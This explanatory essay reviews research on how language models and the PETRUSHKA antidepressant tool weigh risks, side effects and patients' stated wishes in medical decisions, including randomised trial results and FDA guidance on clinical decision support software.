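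Sun and colleagues measure risk attitude by the average height of the fitted curve across all danger ratings, where 1 is the most cautious and 5 the boldest. Five of the six models ranked in the same order in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. It was also erratic in triage. For similar danger ratings, it gave its most common urgency level only 66% of the time, while three of the other models gave theirs every time.

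Leaving out the one model that doesn't fit makes the result look tidier than it is. But five models would fall into the same order in all three tasks by chance only once in 14,400 attempts, or at most about once in 2,400 if any one of the six could be left out. Something about these models therefore seems stable across tasks.

It may not be their attitude to risk, though. Suppose two models assign urgency level 2 to the same patients, but one rates their danger at 80 and the other at 50. The first model appears to need more danger before it acts, so the method counts it as bolder, even though every patient gets the same treatment from both. A model that usually gives high numbers would look bold in all three tasks.

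Sun and colleagues also found that the models' attitudes to risk covered a much narrower range than the people's, which ran from very cautious to very bold. This is partly to be expected, because six models will usually cover a narrower range than 100 people even if both come from the same distribution. They suggest that training on human feedback pulls models towards an average attitude, which is plausible, but they have no data on training to confirm it. If the range really is narrow, a hospital would gain little by offering patients a choice between these models, and very cautious or very bold patients might find none that matches their attitude.

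A triage level is also a limited guide to how a model chooses treatments. It determines how soon someone sees the patient, and rating a patient as too urgent mostly harms other people in the waiting room, whereas a treatment can harm the patient who receives it. Caution in triage therefore means doing more, sooner, while caution in treatment can mean doing less. The simulation also didn't include the patient's wishes, and it penalised rating a patient too low more heavily than rating one too high, so some of the caution may be a response to those penalties.

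### What a missed emergency costs

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) studied triage using probabilities, which are easier to interpret than danger ratings. They asked a model how likely it was that a patient needed emergency care, and asked in a separate query whether to send the patient to the emergency department, so that neither answer could influence the other. Comparing the answers across many cases shows the probability at which the model starts to refer patients. The 1975 threshold formula converts that probability into the weight of a missed emergency relative to a needless referral in the model's decisions. A model that refers patients from a probability of 1 in 11 behaves as if a missed emergency were ten times as bad as a needless referral.

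Yamin and colleagues wanted to explain why ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, had performed poorly in a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues earlier in 2026. The service recognised only 48% of emergencies and unnecessarily sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital. The newer models that Yamin and colleagues tested recognised 94–100% of the emergencies, with false alarm rates of 12–28%. But all of the models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran the service, were good at ranking patients by how likely they were to need emergency care. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the problem was an implicit preference against sending people to hospital.

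They then told the models in plain language how much worse a missed emergency was than a needless referral. When the stated ratio was 5 or 10 to 1, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini referred rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals.

The evidence for a hidden preference is less clear than this suggests. Relative to their own probability estimates, all the models, including GPT-5-mini, leaned towards safety by default, some moderately and some strongly. A preference against referral therefore would not explain GPT-5-mini's mistakes well. Its probabilities may simply have been too low. A model that treats a missed emergency as five times as bad as a needless visit should refer patients when the probability of an emergency is 17% or higher. If it puts the probability at 10% for patients whose real chance is 40%, it will still keep them at home. Yamin and colleagues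 did find that most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they didn't match how often patients actually needed emergency care.

The 64 emergencies in the main analysis also seem to come from only four basic stories, because the researchers who wrote the cases made 16 versions of each by changing details such as the patient's race and sex. A tool could therefore score about 48% by getting two of the stories right. Yamin and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, because the version in question was no longer available and OpenAI hadn't published its system prompt.

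Their tests of instructions used a larger set of 1,248 cases and seven cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. They covered 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction, but by less than the instruction called for. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely moved with reasoning switched off.

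An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, including heart disease and fever in children, in which a model could also defer the decision. The models' decisions were fairly consistent with their own probabilities and a fixed set of penalties, but all the models struggled to adopt penalties given in the prompt. The later study's better results could be due to its newer models or its simpler yes-or-no decision.

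The earlier study also found that models were poor at describing the penalties for errors that best explained their own decisions. A doctor who asks a model how it weighs a missed disease against a false alarm may therefore get a clear answer that doesn't match the model's recommendations.

### One model instead of many doctors

Nearly everyone agrees which of the two main errors in emergency referral is worse, but many treatment decisions involve values that are harder to rank. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* compares 12 models with 25 US physicians on 50 dilemmas. In one, the choice is whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will or let them leave. Holding the patient may prevent harm but overrides their autonomy.

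The researchers labelled each option according to whether it promotes or violates four principles of medical ethics: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and being fair. They then estimated the weights that best explained each model's choices. If d is the difference between the two options on a principle and w is its weight, then

log-odds of choosing option 1 = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄.

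The physicians as a group gave more weight to the patient's wishes than to fairness or avoiding harm. The models differed from one another, but most were within the range of the individual physicians. These estimates depend heavily on the labels, which are debatable. When other physicians relabelled the options, any two agreed only 59% of the time, though they seldom gave opposite labels.

The models' consistency doesn't depend on the labels. In 82% of cases, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten. But in 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had support from more than 70% of physicians.

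When doctors are split 55 to 45, the advice a patient gets depends partly on who is on duty, and a consistent model avoids this arbitrary variation. But a patient who disagrees with one doctor can ask another, while a second opinion from the same model will nearly always match the first. This makes it more important that the model responds to what the patient wants.

### What a stated wish changes

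Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, measured this directly, partly to supply data for proposed labels that would disclose a model's values. He used two cases based on the notes of US Medicaid patients. One patient was on chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. To each case he added either one of 12 statements from the patient or a note that the patient had stated no preference. The statements covered quality of life, risk, cost, treatment burden, natural remedies and how much the patient wanted to decide alone. He gave every version of both cases to four models, for a total of 104 trials.

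Each model gave a recommendation and rated that recommendation's aggressiveness from 1 to 5. When the patient stated no preference, the average rating was 2.0 for both Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, 3.0 for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.5 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 gave a 4 for the heart case and a 3 for the cancer case, so a model's average can hide differences between specialties.

Every model reported that it had considered the patient's wishes whenever there were any. This means little, because the system prompt told the models to take stated preferences into account, and the report was just a true-or-false field that each model filled in about itself. The scores shifted by an average of 0.13 to 0.27 of the possible range, or about 0.5 to 1.1 points. (The paper also describes this as 3% to 7% of the range, apparently because it divides by the four-point range twice.)

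Basu concludes that the models acknowledge patients' values without adjusting their advice in proportion. But four of the 12 statements included in the average concerned treatment burden and how much the patient wanted to decide, and he didn't expect those four to make the advice more or less aggressive. The index also divides every shift by four points, although a model that starts at 2 can fall by only one point.

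The results differ for the two statements about risk. In one, the patient is "willing to take higher risks for a chance at better outcomes". In the other, the patient prefers "the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller". The scores below are calculated from the shifts Basu reports, assuming each was in the direction the patient asked for.

| Model | No stated preference | Willing to take risks | Prefers the safest option |
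|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The models differ by up to 1.5 points by default, but all reach 4.0 for the patient who accepts risk. If this pattern held more generally, the choice of model would matter most for patients whose wishes nobody had entered. Whether doctors ask patients about their wishes might then matter more than which model the hospital bought.

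The data are far too limited to establish that. There were only two cases, each model received each version once, and four of the 104 answers were unreadable, including two for patients willing to take risks. The models also scored their own recommendations, so a model could respond to the words "higher risks" by writing a 4 next to the same treatment it would have recommended anyway. Independent clinicians would have to read the recommendations to find out whether this happened, and Basu plans a larger study in which they do.

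Some wishes had little effect. When patients asked for a cheaper option, the aggressiveness scores of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro didn't change. This may be reasonable, since a cheaper treatment isn't necessarily a milder one, and switching from a branded drug to a generic wouldn't change the score.

Basu also tried six prompt changes on GPT-5.2, using only the heart case. Asking the model to score each treatment against several criteria, or to state its own default leaning first, raised the number of shifts in the expected direction from four out of eight to five. Asking it to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average shift. None of the differences was statistically significant. Using a second prompt to check the advice against the patient's wishes made no difference, but the set-up did not use the check to revise the advice.

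### Physicians who consult a model

These studies tested models on their own, while in practice a doctor usually decides. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2025), in which 92 practising physicians worked through cases about management, such as which tests and treatments to choose under uncertainty. Expert graders gave higher scores to physicians who had GPT-4 as well as their usual resources than to those with the usual resources alone. The physicians with GPT-4 also spent more time on each case. GPT-4 without a physician scored about as well as the physicians who used it.

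The trial is good evidence that a language model can change physicians' decisions, at least on written cases. It is weaker evidence that the decisions suited patients better, because graders who score a management plan apply their own view of which risks are worth taking. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as physicians using it, which could mean that the physicians adopted much of its advice, including any leaning it had, or that they reached equally good plans in their own way.

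GPT-4 is several generations old. Studies by Sun, Basu, Yamin and their colleagues have since tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, among others, but they examined the models' own answers, not what physicians did with them. Models can differ a lot in their default leanings, so GPT-4's effect on physicians' choices may not hold for other models.

Rahdari and colleagues watched 12 clinicians work on complex cases and found that most used the model like a reference book. They gave it plenty of detail about the patient, then skimmed the answer for something that confirmed their view. A doctor who reads this way may be fairly well protected from a model's leaning, but will also miss a useful warning that the patient's wishes point to another treatment. The clinicians read the answers more critically when the software displayed the reasoning visually. They also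 disliked probabilistic language, which is a problem for any display meant to show how close a decision was.

### Probing a model from outside

A hospital can work out a language model's values from its choices, by writing a case with fixed probabilities and changing one detail at a time until the advice changes. It can't inspect the model's weights the way it can read the AI Clinician's reward function, and asking the model about its values isn't reliable.

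Take a patient with atrial fibrillation for whom an anticoagulant would prevent 6 strokes per 1,000 patients a year. The hospital states this in the case and varies the number of brain bleeds the drug causes, from 1 to 12 per 1,000. If the model recommends the drug up to 4 bleeds and advises against it beyond that, it treats a bleed as about 1.5 times as bad as a stroke. The hospital then adds a sentence about what the patient wants and repeats the series. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

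| What the patient says | Advice changes at | Implied weight of a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 bleeds | 1.5 |
| "A disabling stroke is what I fear most." | 6 bleeds | 1.0 |
| "A bleed in the brain is what I fear most." | 4 bleeds | 1.5 |

This model's recommendations change in response to a patient's stated fear of strokes but not a stated fear of bleeds. A doctor who tried only one of the two statements could easily conclude that the model takes patients' wishes into account, or that it doesn't.

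A different series can measure the model's attitude to risk, using the earlier choice between 5 certain years of life and a gamble on 10. The hospital raises the chance of surviving the gamble in steps and notes whether the model switches to the gamble near 50%, as a risk-neutral rule would, or only near 71%, as a rule based on the square-root curve would. The choice should be part of a realistic case, because a model may calculate the average when it recognises a textbook gamble but behave quite differently with a real patient's notes.

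Several precautions would make the results more reliable:

- Run each version about ten times, since answers can vary, and swap the order of the options.
- Describe the outcomes once as survival and once as deaths. If the advice changes, the model has a framing effect like the one McNeil and colleagues found in people.
- Ask in a separate query how likely each outcome is. A model may disregard the stated figures in favour of what it learned in training, and the implied weight would then be wrong.
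- Use the system prompt and reasoning setting that doctors will actually use. Yamin and colleagues found that the default cost ratio changed with the reasoning setting.

Testing every combination of twelve bleeding rates, three versions of the patient's wishes and two wordings ten times would take 720 queries, which a computer can send automatically. Writing realistic cases and checking the answers would take more work.

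The hospital would have to repeat the test whenever the model changes. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, a series of choices between a guaranteed number of points and a 50-50 gamble. GPT-4.1 gambled the most, about as often as a comparison group of 747 people. The models' aversion to losses fell from version to version, while the curvature of their utility for points did not change significantly. The choices involved points in a game rather than years of life, but the result suggests that an update may change a model's attitude to risk.

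If the test reveals a leaning that the hospital doesn't want, the hospital can state the desired weights in the system prompt and test again. Yamin and colleagues also suggest a method that doesn't rely on the model following instructions. The model supplies only a probability, and separate software applies a cut-off. The hospital chooses this cut-off using cases its own clinicians have reviewed. This can work even if the probabilities are consistently too high or too low, as long as the model ranks patients correctly.

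A separate cut-off works well for a yes-or-no decision such as an emergency referral. A single probability is not enough to choose among several drugs that differ in benefit and side effects. The software would need an estimate of each outcome for each drug, and someone would have to ask the patient how much each outcome matters.

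## PETRUSHKA: ranking antidepressants by the patient's own priorities

PETRUSHKA, a web tool developed at the University of Oxford, helps doctors and patients choose an antidepressant. Patients indicate which side effects they most want to avoid, and the tool uses their answers to rank the drugs. This is close to the value-flexible design that McDougall proposed for cancer software.

Antidepressants suit this approach because doctors can choose among many of them and can't reliably predict which will suit a patient. Tomlinson, Furukawa and colleagues set out the project's plan in *Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression* (2019). They note that most people prescribed an antidepressant get less than 30 days' supply, although a fair test of a drug takes 6–8 weeks. Early side effects and patients' doubts that the drug is helping much are among the main reasons. Patients who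 can live with the side effects are more likely to take the drug long enough to find out whether it works.

### From patient data to a shortlist

Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, describe the finished tool. For each drug it predicts how severe the patient's symptoms will be after eight weeks, how likely the patient is to have stopped taking it for any reason, and how likely each of 30 common side effects is. It works in six steps:

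1. Doctor and patient enter details such as age, symptoms, earlier treatment, other illnesses and current medicines. The doctor can exclude drugs that would be unsuitable.
2. A model trained on the health records of 187,757 English patients who took fluoxetine predicts the patient's symptoms on that drug.
3. A second model, trained on 130 trials with about 40,000 participants, estimates how much better or worse the patient would do on each of the other drugs. The software adds this difference to the fluoxetine prediction.
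4. For dropout and side effects, the software estimates the patient's risk on a reference drug and multiplies the odds by a factor for each other drug, taken from trial results.
5. The patient selects and ranks the side effects that would be most troublesome. Patients who don't want to do this can skip it.
6. The software combines the predictions and the ranking into a score between 0 and 1 for each drug, and shows the three drugs with the highest scores.

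On the screen, dots show how strongly the tool recommends each of the three drugs, and bars and numbers show the risk of the five side effects the patient selected. A drug's name appears only after the patient has chosen it, which presumably stops patients from picking a drug because they have heard of it. The doctor can also see the predictions for all 30 side effects.

The ranking is less personalized than one might expect from the amount of data. The software adds the same fluoxetine prediction to every drug's result, so the 187,757 health records affect a patient's predicted outcome but not which drug ranks first for efficacy. For dropout and side effects, the software uses one factor per drug for all patients. If it predicts more nausea with one drug than another for one patient, it does so for every patient, and only the size of the difference varies.

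The side effect predictions are also fairly weak. Only 12 of the 30 side effects had enough data for a model based on the patient's own characteristics. The researchers kept such a model if its AUC, which measures how well it separates patients who get the side effect from those who don't, was at least 0.55, compared with 0.5 for guessing. For the other side effects, the tool uses combined results from trials. Tomlinson and colleagues had planned to test the models on patients from a separate area, but Ostinelli and colleagues report only internal validation.

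### How the score weighs benefits against side effects

Ostinelli and colleagues publish the main weights, which are one third of the score each for efficacy, dropout and side effects. The patient's ranking determines only how the software divides the side-effect third among individual side effects.

The tool therefore gives a patient no way to enter that she would accept almost any side effect to be rid of her depression, or that her symptoms are milder and she would give up some of the benefit to avoid side effects altogether. The developers made that trade-off for both kinds of patient, though they describe the equal weights as a choice for the first version.

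Equal weights also count side effects twice, because side effects are a common reason for dropping out. If many people stop taking a drug because they gain weight, the drug loses points for dropout even when the patient has said she doesn't mind gaining weight.

The published description of the rule omits the "partial value functions", which turn a prediction such as a 10% risk of nausea into a value that the software can add up, and the formula that turns a patient's ranking into weights. The developers offer their code on request.

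An example with two invented drugs shows why these details matter. Drug X helps 60% of patients and causes weight gain in 30%. Drug Y helps 55% and causes weight gain in 10%. A simple score would be

score = response − w × weight gain,

where w is how much one case of weight gain counts against one response.

| w | Drug X | Drug Y | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57 | 54 | X |
| 0.25 | 52.5 | 52.5 | Tie |
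| 0.5 | 45 | 50 | Y |

X ranks higher when w is below 0.25, and Y ranks higher when it is above. At w = 0.25 the two tie, and the patient would accept four extra cases of weight gain in a group of people like her in exchange for one more recovery from depression.

If PETRUSHKA used the percentages directly as values, and X and Y differed only in response and weight gain, Y would rank above X when the patient gave weight gain more than 25% of the side-effect third. A patient who selected five side effects and cared about them equally would give weight gain 20%, so X would rank first, while a patient who cared equally about only three would give it 33%, so Y would.

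Many scoring systems instead give 0 to the worst drug on the list and 1 to the best. Suppose response rates on the list range from 45% to 65%, and rates of weight gain from 5% to 45%. X's advantage in response is now a quarter of the range, and its disadvantage in weight gain is half the range. Y therefore ranks above X only if weight gain gets more than 50% of the side-effect third. The patient who cared about three side effects now gets X.

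This kind of scale can also reverse the ranking of two drugs when a third is excluded. If the doctor excludes the drug with 45% weight gain, and X becomes the worst drug left on that measure, the range shrinks to 5–30%. Y then needs only about 31% of the side-effect third to win, so the same patient gets Y instead of X, although nothing about her or either drug has changed. The published description doesn't show whether PETRUSHKA could behave like this.

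### What a weighted score leaves out

In the invented example, a patient who gains two kilograms counts the same as one who gains twenty. The score also leaves out how long a side effect lasts and whether the drug helps the patient who has it. A patient might accept weight gain if her depression lifts but find it unbearable if it doesn't.

A weighted score also doesn't let a patient refuse a side effect absolutely, because good results elsewhere can make up for it. *Extending the Impact of Mood Disorder Care Through Treatment Optimization and Accessibility*, a journal editorial, calls the side effects that patients rank in PETRUSHKA "deal-breakers", but a real deal-breaker would remove a drug from the list. Instead, the patient would have to notice the problem on the screen, or the doctor would have to exclude the drug by hand.

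Ostinelli and colleagues acknowledge that the tool omits some side effects that matter to patients, such as emotional blunting. A patient whose main concern is emotional blunting therefore can't enter it as a priority.

The ranking also doesn't take into account the patient's attitude to risk. The score for X and Y averages one point for a response minus w for weight gain, so it is risk-neutral about those points. If w = 0.2 and response and weight gain occur independently, X scores slightly higher than Y, with 54 points per 100 patients compared with 53. But 12% of patients on X gain weight and stay depressed, compared with 4.5% on Y, so a risk-averse patient might prefer Y.

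If drugs are ranked by their worst tenth of outcomes, Y is better, scoring −9 points against −20. A patient could agree with every weight in the calculation and still prefer Y because she wants to avoid ending up depressed and heavier. PETRUSHKA has no question about this preference and couldn't use the answer, because its efficacy model predicts one symptom score per drug. That score doesn't distinguish a drug that helps nearly everyone a little from one that helps some people a lot and others not at all.

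### The randomised trial

Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues tested PETRUSHKA in a trial published in *JAMA* as *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (2026). They randomly assigned 540 adults at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK to either PETRUSHKA or usual care, in which the doctor chose the drug without the tool. The main analysis included 493 participants.

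| | PETRUSHKA | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the prescribed drug by 8 weeks | 41 of 241 (17%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |
| Stopped it because of adverse events by 8 weeks | 22 of 241 (9%) | 39 of 252 (16%) |
| Average depression score at 24 weeks (0–27, lower is better) | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Average anxiety score at 24 weeks (0–21, lower is better) | 4.6 | 5.8 |

The tool reduced the risk of stopping the drug by 38% (adjusted relative risk 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88). About one more patient in ten stayed on the drug, which matches the difference that Tomlinson and colleagues had said in advance would matter clinically.

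Under the protocol, patients who change drugs also count as having stopped, so a patient who stopped may still be in treatment. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that 15 patients in the PETRUSHKA group and 27 in usual care had switched antidepressants by 8 weeks. If the totals in the table include all of these patients, 11% of the PETRUSHKA group and 17% of the usual care group had stopped without a replacement.

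The evidence that PETRUSHKA reduced depression is weaker. Symptoms didn't differ significantly between the groups at 8 weeks. At 24 weeks the adjusted difference in depression scores was 1.92 points in favour of PETRUSHKA, but only 129 people in each group provided data, fewer than half of those who started. If patients who were doing badly dropped out of one group more often than the other, the comparison could overstate or understate the benefit.

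The patients also rated their own symptoms and knew whether the tool had helped to choose their drug. Psychiatric News Alert's *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) reports that assessors who did not know this found no significant difference in symptoms at 8 or 24 weeks. The trial is good evidence that PETRUSHKA helps people stay on their first drug, but weak evidence that it relieves depression. This weakens the case for the tool somewhat, because a patient who keeps taking a drug that doesn't help still counts as a success at 8 weeks.

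The tool seemed to help only in primary care, where 16% of patients stopped their drug with PETRUSHKA and 28% without it. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists already know enough about the different drugs to choose well. But subtracting the primary care patients from the totals leaves 33 who saw psychiatrists, all in Canada. Of these, 5 of 15 stopped with PETRUSHKA and 3 of 18 without it. These numbers are too small to show whether psychiatrists would benefit from the tool.

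### Predictions, questions or different drugs

The trial compared the whole package with usual care, so it can't show which part worked. In the HCPLive interview *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani acknowledges that the trial can't separate the effect of matching drugs to patients better from the effect of asking patients what they want. People who have helped to choose a drug may be more willing to keep taking it, even if the software's predictions are useless.

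The tool may also have worked by getting doctors to prescribe different drugs. Psychiatric News Alert reports that 81% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group received mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine, while 52% of those in usual care received sertraline. If those three drugs are easier to stay on, a printed list with them at the top might have worked about as well, without any predictions or questions.

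Adverse events account for about six of the ten percentage points between the groups. This could be because the tool predicted side effects well, because patients put up with side effects they had chosen to accept, or because the three favoured drugs are easier for most people to tolerate. The tool's individual predictions seem the least likely to explain much, because it ranks the drugs in the same order for every patient on dropout and on each side effect.

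A factorial trial could separate these effects. One group would get only the questions about preferences, another only the predictions, a third both, and a fourth neither. A fifth group, whose doctors received a fixed list of drugs, would show how much of the overall effect comes from the change in prescribing.

Blinding would be harder but possible. Gratzer (2026), in *From the Editor*, quotes the *JAMA* paper's explanation that a double-blind trial would have been unethical because a placebo tool would have given random and possibly harmful recommendations. But a comparison tool could instead ask the same questions and rank the drugs by their average trial results, ignoring the patient's clinical details. Patients couldn't tell the two tools apart, and the drugs they received would still be reasonable choices. Cipriani told HCPLive that the next study will be double-blind.

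Gregory Simon of Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute wrote the editorial that accompanied the trial. Gratzer quotes him as saying that early research on personalising depression treatment "yielded decades of disappointment". Clinical subtypes of depression, genetic tests and brain imaging all failed to predict reliably which drug would work for whom. Simon expects that choosing drugs by their expected benefits and side effects will help patients sooner than choosing them by how they are thought to work. He also argues that asking about preferences adds little cost, risk or delay.

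That is a good argument for asking patients about their priorities, even though the trial can't show how much asking contributed. The editorial's title, "Picking antidepressants—patient preferences beat biomarkers", goes further than the evidence, because the trial had no biomarker-guided group.

A more recent trial, which compared prescribing guided by genetic tests with usual care, makes the contrast look less sharp (summarised in 2 Minute Medicine, 2026). Depression scores didn't differ significantly at three months, but at six months 48% of patients in the genetic testing group were in remission, compared with 39% in usual care. Both trials found an improvement in patients' own ratings only after about six months.

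### What asking patients achieves elsewhere

Many other trials have tested tools that inform patients about their options and help them work out what they want. The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) covers 209 studies of 71 decisions, though only 10 of the studies were about mental health treatments.

The aids clearly help patients understand their options. *The Meaning of Screening*, citing the review, reports that they raised knowledge by 12 points on a 100-point scale. *Do decision aids improve clinical practice?* reports that almost twice as many people could judge their chances accurately, and that about 30% fewer felt they had been passive in the decision.

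In *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review*, Jenkins adds that the match between patients' values and their choices became clearer. *The Meaning of Screening* links better-matched choices to aids that include a specific exercise for clarifying values. PETRUSHKA's ranking is such an exercise, but it covers only side effects, so it can't help a patient weigh them against recovery.

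Treatments can match patients' values better without any change in how many people choose each one. If an aid persuades ten patients who want less treatment to stop and ten who want more to start, the totals stay the same. The anticoagulation aids improved conversations but hardly changed prescriptions. PETRUSHKA changed prescriptions a great deal, but that doesn't prove that patients' values had more influence, because the software's predictions and fixed weights also affected the choice.

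Jordan (2024), in a summary for Cochrane New Zealand, points out that the review found too little evidence on whether patients stick with the option they chose, and that no study measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences. The PETRUSHKA trial helps to fill the first gap. To fill the second, researchers could check whether patients had fewer of the side effects they had ranked highest. That would test the idea behind the tool more directly than counting how many patients stay on their drug.

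### Preferences that change and the time it takes to ask

Patients using PETRUSHKA state their preferences once, when they start a new drug. The lung cancer experiments showed that wording can change people's choices, and someone who has never had a side effect may misjudge how much it would bother her. Patients are also depressed when they answer. Someone who cares little about sex during an episode may care a lot once she feels better and the drug's sexual side effects have become the main problem.

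This is a serious objection to treating the ranking as permanent, but a weaker one to asking patients about their priorities. A doctor who doesn't ask still has to choose a drug, and has to guess which side effects the patient would mind. And unlike a patient who has had lung surgery, a patient on an antidepressant can revise the choice after a few weeks, when she knows what the side effects are like.

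The developers have reduced one source of error by writing a plain-language glossary of side effects with patients. They could reduce others by asking patients again at a follow-up visit, or by having the software repeat the calculation with slightly different answers. If the same drug still ranks first, it doesn't matter much that the patient was unsure whether nausea or insomnia was worse. If the order changes, the screen could show the drugs as tied and highlight which of her answers changed the order.

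The extra time seems modest. The University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* puts it at three minutes. *Do decision aids improve clinical practice?* reports that consultations with a decision aid took about a minute and a half longer on average in the Cochrane review.

The three minutes may not include all the work, though. The prediction models use the patient's medical history, including any childhood maltreatment, and scores on the Hamilton scale, a 17-item assessment that a clinician carries out. In the trial, staff entered the questionnaires and demographic details on a separate platform. A busy GP might spend longer collecting this information than asking about side effects. If a factorial trial showed that the individual predictions add little, a simpler version could skip most of this data collection and keep the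 questions about side effects.

### Whether patients trust advice supported by AI

Patients also have to be willing to act on the advice. Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues surveyed 1,185 US adults in the summer of 2024 for *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (2026). Each participant read six scenarios, including one about depression. The recommendations came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a simple risk calculator or a doctor with AI.

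People trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least. The odds of trusting the recommendation were about 40% lower when the doctor used AI than when the doctor used a calculator. The odds of intending to follow it were only 16% lower, so many people might act on advice they don't fully trust. Although trust was highest for the doctor alone, the largest group preferred the doctor with a calculator.

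The survey's definitions may have caused part of the difference. Participants read that a calculator's results are easy to explain because it uses simple maths, while the rules behind an AI's prediction can't always be explained. This is a fair description of many systems, but it gave participants a reason to distrust AI just before they were asked whether they trusted it.

Trust was lower for depression than for sepsis, whatever the source of the advice. But the depression scenario was about whether to have a psychiatric evaluation, and the sepsis scenario was about treatment for a relative in intensive care, so the difference may reflect the decisions more than the illnesses. None of the six scenarios included a choice between drugs or described software that asked patients about their priorities. The University of Oxford calls PETRUSHKA "AI-driven", which might put some patients off, but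 they would also see on the screen the side effects they had chosen as priorities.

Patients can also trust software too much. In *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Dullabh, Zott and colleagues warn that people may mistake a language model's confident tone for accuracy. PETRUSHKA shows a row of dots instead of text, but the dots can look just as confident. A patient who sees a strong recommendation after ranking side effects might reasonably assume that her priorities determined the result, when they could affect at most a third of the score.

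## What regulators and labels require tools to disclose

PETRUSHKA's developers published its main weights in a journal article, where a doctor can look them up. For most tools in daily use, what a doctor can learn depends on what regulators require developers to disclose.

A hypothetical anticoagulant tool treats a brain bleed as 1.5 times as bad as a stroke. For a patient near the cut-off, its recommendation would change if that weight rose to 1.67. A physician who knew both numbers would see that the patient's own fear of bleeding could change the recommendation. US and EU rules cover much other information about such a tool, but they don't clearly require developers to disclose either number.

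### The US exemption for decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets four conditions, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
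- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails the fourth condition is a device and may need FDA clearance, which gives developers a reason to be open. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, the information it needs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the output identify anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

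On a strict reading, the "basis" of a recommendation includes the weight of 1.5, because a physician who can't see the weight can't check why the tool favours the drug. One of FDA's examples supports this reading. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs can qualify for the exemption if, among other things, it shows the physician "the basis of the prioritization".

But the guidance does not list value weights as something to disclose, and its examples of a general method include "expert panel" and "statistical modeling". Watson for Oncology could have fit the "expert panel" description without revealing how its specialists weighed numb fingers against survival.

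In another example, FDA considers software that ranks treatments for depression a device because it doesn't provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient or show the warnings from the drugs' labels. If the developer added this information, the software would presumably no longer count as a device, even if the physician still couldn't tell whether the ranking gave more weight to relieving depression or to avoiding side effects.

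### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

FDA issued its previous guidance in 2022. It published a revision on 6 January 2026 and a corrected version on 29 January.

| Type of software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one recommendation instead of a list | Device | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions |
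| Gives a risk score for a specific condition | Device | FDA applies the same leniency to some scores, such as long-term cardiovascular risk |
| Supports time-critical decisions | Device | Device |

The law firm Frier Levitt notes that critics thought FDA's earlier guidance forced developers to invent alternatives when clinical guidelines pointed to a single best option. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the revision as softening FDA's position while keeping the same overall approach.

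The new policy on risk scores could help physicians see the trade-off. Birch and colleagues favoured showing the probability, so that clinician and patient could apply their own cut-off. But under the 2022 guidance, a tool that displayed a risk score was a device, while one that ranked treatments by hidden weights could be exempt, so developers had some reason to hide the score even though it was more useful.

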